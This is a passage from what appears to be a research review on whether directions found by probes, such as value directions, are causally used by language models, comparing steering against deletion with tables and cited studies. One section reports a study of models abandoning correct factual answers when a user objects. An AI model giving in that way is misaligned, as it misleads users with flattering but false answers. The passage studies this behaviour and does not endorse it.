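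So training can make a model depend more on a direction that it previously hardly used. This result comes from a single training run, and even after training, most of the announcement's effect survived the removal. The interventions covered only the last token before each move, so the model could still have picked up the announcement from earlier tokens.

Steering, by contrast, appeared to weaken after training. The natural displacement changed 1.0% of moves, down from 3.8%. Li and colleagues point out that the trained model behaves more predictably, so the same displacement changes fewer moves, as it does when a model strongly prefers one of two options. Shifts in log-odds would show whether the direction's influence had fallen.

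In a second model, Gemma-3-4B, the natural displacement changed about 14% of moves, compared with roughly 60% for the announcement. Removing the direction reduced the difference between good and bad announcements from about 0.51 to 0.45. Both effects are larger relative to the announcement than in Qwen, which fits the idea that gain and dependence rise together, although two models are weak evidence.

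The Gemma experiment may also help explain the puzzling random-control results in Gilg and colleagues' test. In Gemma-3-4B, the direction carried a large background component that stayed the same across announcements, and deleting all of it changed about half of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore set the component to its average instead of zero. If the random directions in the larger Gemma model overlapped more with such a background than the value direction did, deleting them would have done more damage for reasons unrelated to preferences. Replacing each component with its average over tasks would remove the differences between tasks but keep the background.

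### Why readable directions can have little effect

A model can represent a quantity without using it to make a particular choice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which a probe could detect how a prompt framed a moral question, but the probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the one behind the model's verdicts and had no measurable effect on them.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for such gaps throughout training. The experiment used six models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with published training snapshots. At each of eight snapshots, Xun trained probes on four kinds of task, then added each probe's direction to see whether this favored the correct answer over the alternatives. The probes were almost perfect from step 1,000 onwards. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, steering had no more effect than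 random directions of the same length. Four of the five exceptions were early in training and shifted the model away from the correct answer, but chance alone would produce about two exceptions.

At step 1,000, the larger models' own answers were barely better than chance, so the probes were presumably detecting something in the wording of the prompts that the models had not yet learned to use. By the end of training, the models answered much better, but steering still had no clear effect. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016 logits. In the two largest models, random directions typically had effects of about 0.03 logits, so a smaller or slower response could have gone undetected there.

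Xun also reports that the effect of steering never exceeded about 0.11% of the "headroom" (the typical size of the activation's component along the direction) at the end of training. This percentage divides a change in logits by a length in activation space, so it is not a fraction of the natural effect. The headroom is still useful for judging the size of the push. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the standard push was about 26 times the headroom at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end. Scaling each push to the natural component, as Li and colleagues did, would make the snapshots easier to compare.

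Shafran and Geva (2026) offer a more general account in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They express the effect of a small push on the probability of a concept's words as the product of three factors. Capacity is how strongly the push changes the output. Responsiveness is how much the context allows those words to become more likely. Alignment is whether the change favours those words over others.

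They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space, equivalent to about 23 to 47 directions depending on the model. Probe directions had only 38% more capacity than random ones.

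For a choice between two answers, the formula becomes simpler. If A and B share all the probability, the product of the three factors is

P(1 − P) × (change in the log-odds of A over B).

The factor P(1 − P) accounts for the flattening near 0% and 100%, and it disappears when the experimenter measures log-odds. Alignment can only be positive or negative, because any change that doesn't favour A favours B. The remaining factor is how far the log-odds move for a given push, which the gain compares with the prediction.

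The directions that best promote a concept also varied with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in later layers. If value works similarly, one fixed direction would produce different gains for different pairs. This is another reason to estimate a gain for each pair, although the variation may be smaller for pairwise choices because every prompt has the same format.

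Shafran and Geva used these results to build probes that steer better. They restricted each probe to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, which improved its steering score by 17% to 118% depending on the model, while its accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The same restriction could help with a value direction, because it would remove many of the parts of w that have no effect on later layers and make the gain too low. It would not guarantee that choices shift by the predicted amount, because it selects directions only by whether they change the output at all. The experimenter would still have to recalibrate the restricted probe against fitted utilities before using it.

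### Does a better probe mean a more important direction?

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, suggest that a probe's quality helps predict whether the model uses the probe's direction. They asked models factual questions, had the user object to correct answers, and looked for a direction that separated the cases where the model gave in from those where it held firm. They scored each direction's separation from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

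| Model | Separation score | Wrong answers after an objection: change when the direction is deleted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so nearly three quarters of the switching remained. Aamir and Bin Adil did not try adding the direction, which should make the model give in more often if the account is right.

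Three models are too few to establish a relationship between probe quality and causal importance, and the interval for the smallest model includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Other results contradict a general rule that more accurate probes find more causally important directions. Xun's nearly perfect probes had no clear effect, and the value probe in Qwen-3.5-122B predicted utilities better than Gemma's but barely steered the model. Jiang found that in Pythia-160M, on a bracket-counting task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. A probe may need some minimum accuracy for its direction to matter, but that clearly isn't sufficient.

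### Routes that are normally idle

Steering can also produce the right effect through a part of the computation that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units. A disconnected unit follows the input but doesn't affect the output. A dormant unit can affect the output but normally stays constant. A working unit follows the input and determines the output. Changing the disconnected and dormant units together, along the diagonal between them, has the same effect on the output as changing the working unit.

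An experimenter who steered along that diagonal would measure a gain of 1. Deletion would be just as misleading, because it would move the dormant unit by the opposite amount and cancel the output completely. Passing both tests therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses a direction.

A ridge probe would avoid the problem in this example. Its weights are a combination of the differences among its training activations, so it gives no weight to a unit that never varied. But Gilg and colleagues trained their probe at the closing token and steered at the tasks' own tokens, where a dimension that varies with utility at the closing token could be dormant.

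*Whose Effect Is It?* notes that steering can activate a dormant route, one the model doesn't normally use, even when the added vector is no longer than the natural difference between two activations. One warning sign is that steering has a larger effect than swapping the entire activation, because a full swap leaves dormant parts at their usual values.

A version of this comparison is possible for value directions, using prompts like Gilg's "You hate cheese". An experimenter could run the same task after a positive and a negative prompt of equal length, then copy the full activations at the task's tokens from one run into the other. The resulting shift in log-odds shows how much of the preference those tokens carry at that layer. Copying only the component along the value direction shows how much of the preference that direction carries, with the dose set by the model's own difference between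 the two runs. If the component alone had a larger effect than the full copy, that would be reason to suspect a dormant route, or opposing influences in the rest of the activation.

### Combining the gain with removal

The linear account predicts that the gain equals the share of each preference that disappears when the experimenter deletes the direction. Results where the gain and this share differ are the most informative.

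| Gain from steering | Effect of deleting the direction | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Preferences disappear | Choices depend on this direction, in the fitted unit |
| Close to 1 | Preferences barely weaken | Other copies take over, the response is nonlinear, or options differ less along the direction at those tokens than the probe's scale implies |
| Far from 1 | Preferences mostly disappear | The model uses the direction, but the probe's unit is wrong |
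| Close to 0 | Preferences barely weaken | The direction contributes little to ordinary choices |

The top row still requires steering and deletion at the options' own tokens, because without that restriction a direction that only carries the finished decision would also pass both tests.

The third row is possible because removal doesn't depend on the length of w. If the probe's weights are twice as long as they should be, the predicted shift doubles and the measured gain falls to half its true value, but removal takes away the same component. A gain of 0.5 with a complete loss of preference after removal would therefore suggest an error in the unit. If only half of the preference disappeared, the direction would more likely carry half of the value.

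Gilg and colleagues' removal result puts Gemma in the second or fourth row, depending on a gain that nobody has measured. The second row would resemble the finding that silencing a brain area may change little even though stimulating it biases choices. The fourth would mean that steering controlled Gemma's choices by using doses far outside the natural range.

An experimenter could tell these apart by deleting the direction in steps. Removing a share k of the difference between two tasks along the direction should leave a preference of (1 − gk)D. Plotting the remaining preference against k gives a dose-response curve whose doses come from the model's own activations. Values of k above 1 reverse the natural difference, and negative values enlarge it. If choices stayed the same for every k between 0 and 1 but began to shift at much larger values, the direction would steer choices effectively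 but play little part in the ones Gemma ordinarily makes.
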